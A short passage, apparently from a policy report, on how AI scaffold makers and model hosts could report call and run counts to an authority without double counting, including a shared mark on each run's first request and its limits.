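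The scaffold makers could prevent the first error by also reporting how many calls their 600 runs contained. They would have to leave out calls to models on customers' own servers, which hosts never receive. If they report 30,000 calls, the authority learns that the runs averaged 50 calls each and that hosted scaffolds account for 60% of the calls that hosts handle. This count serves only as a check, because adding it to the hosts' figure would count 30,000 calls twice.

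Hosts could count runs too if scaffolds marked the first request of each run. Each host would report only the marked requests, so a run that used two hosts would appear once, in the report of the host it reached first. If host A reported 700 runs and host B reported 300, the total would be 1,000. The mark would be the same for everyone and contain nothing that could identify a person. However, the count would depend on scaffolds applying the mark correctly, and a host would still not know how long a run lasted after it moved to another host.
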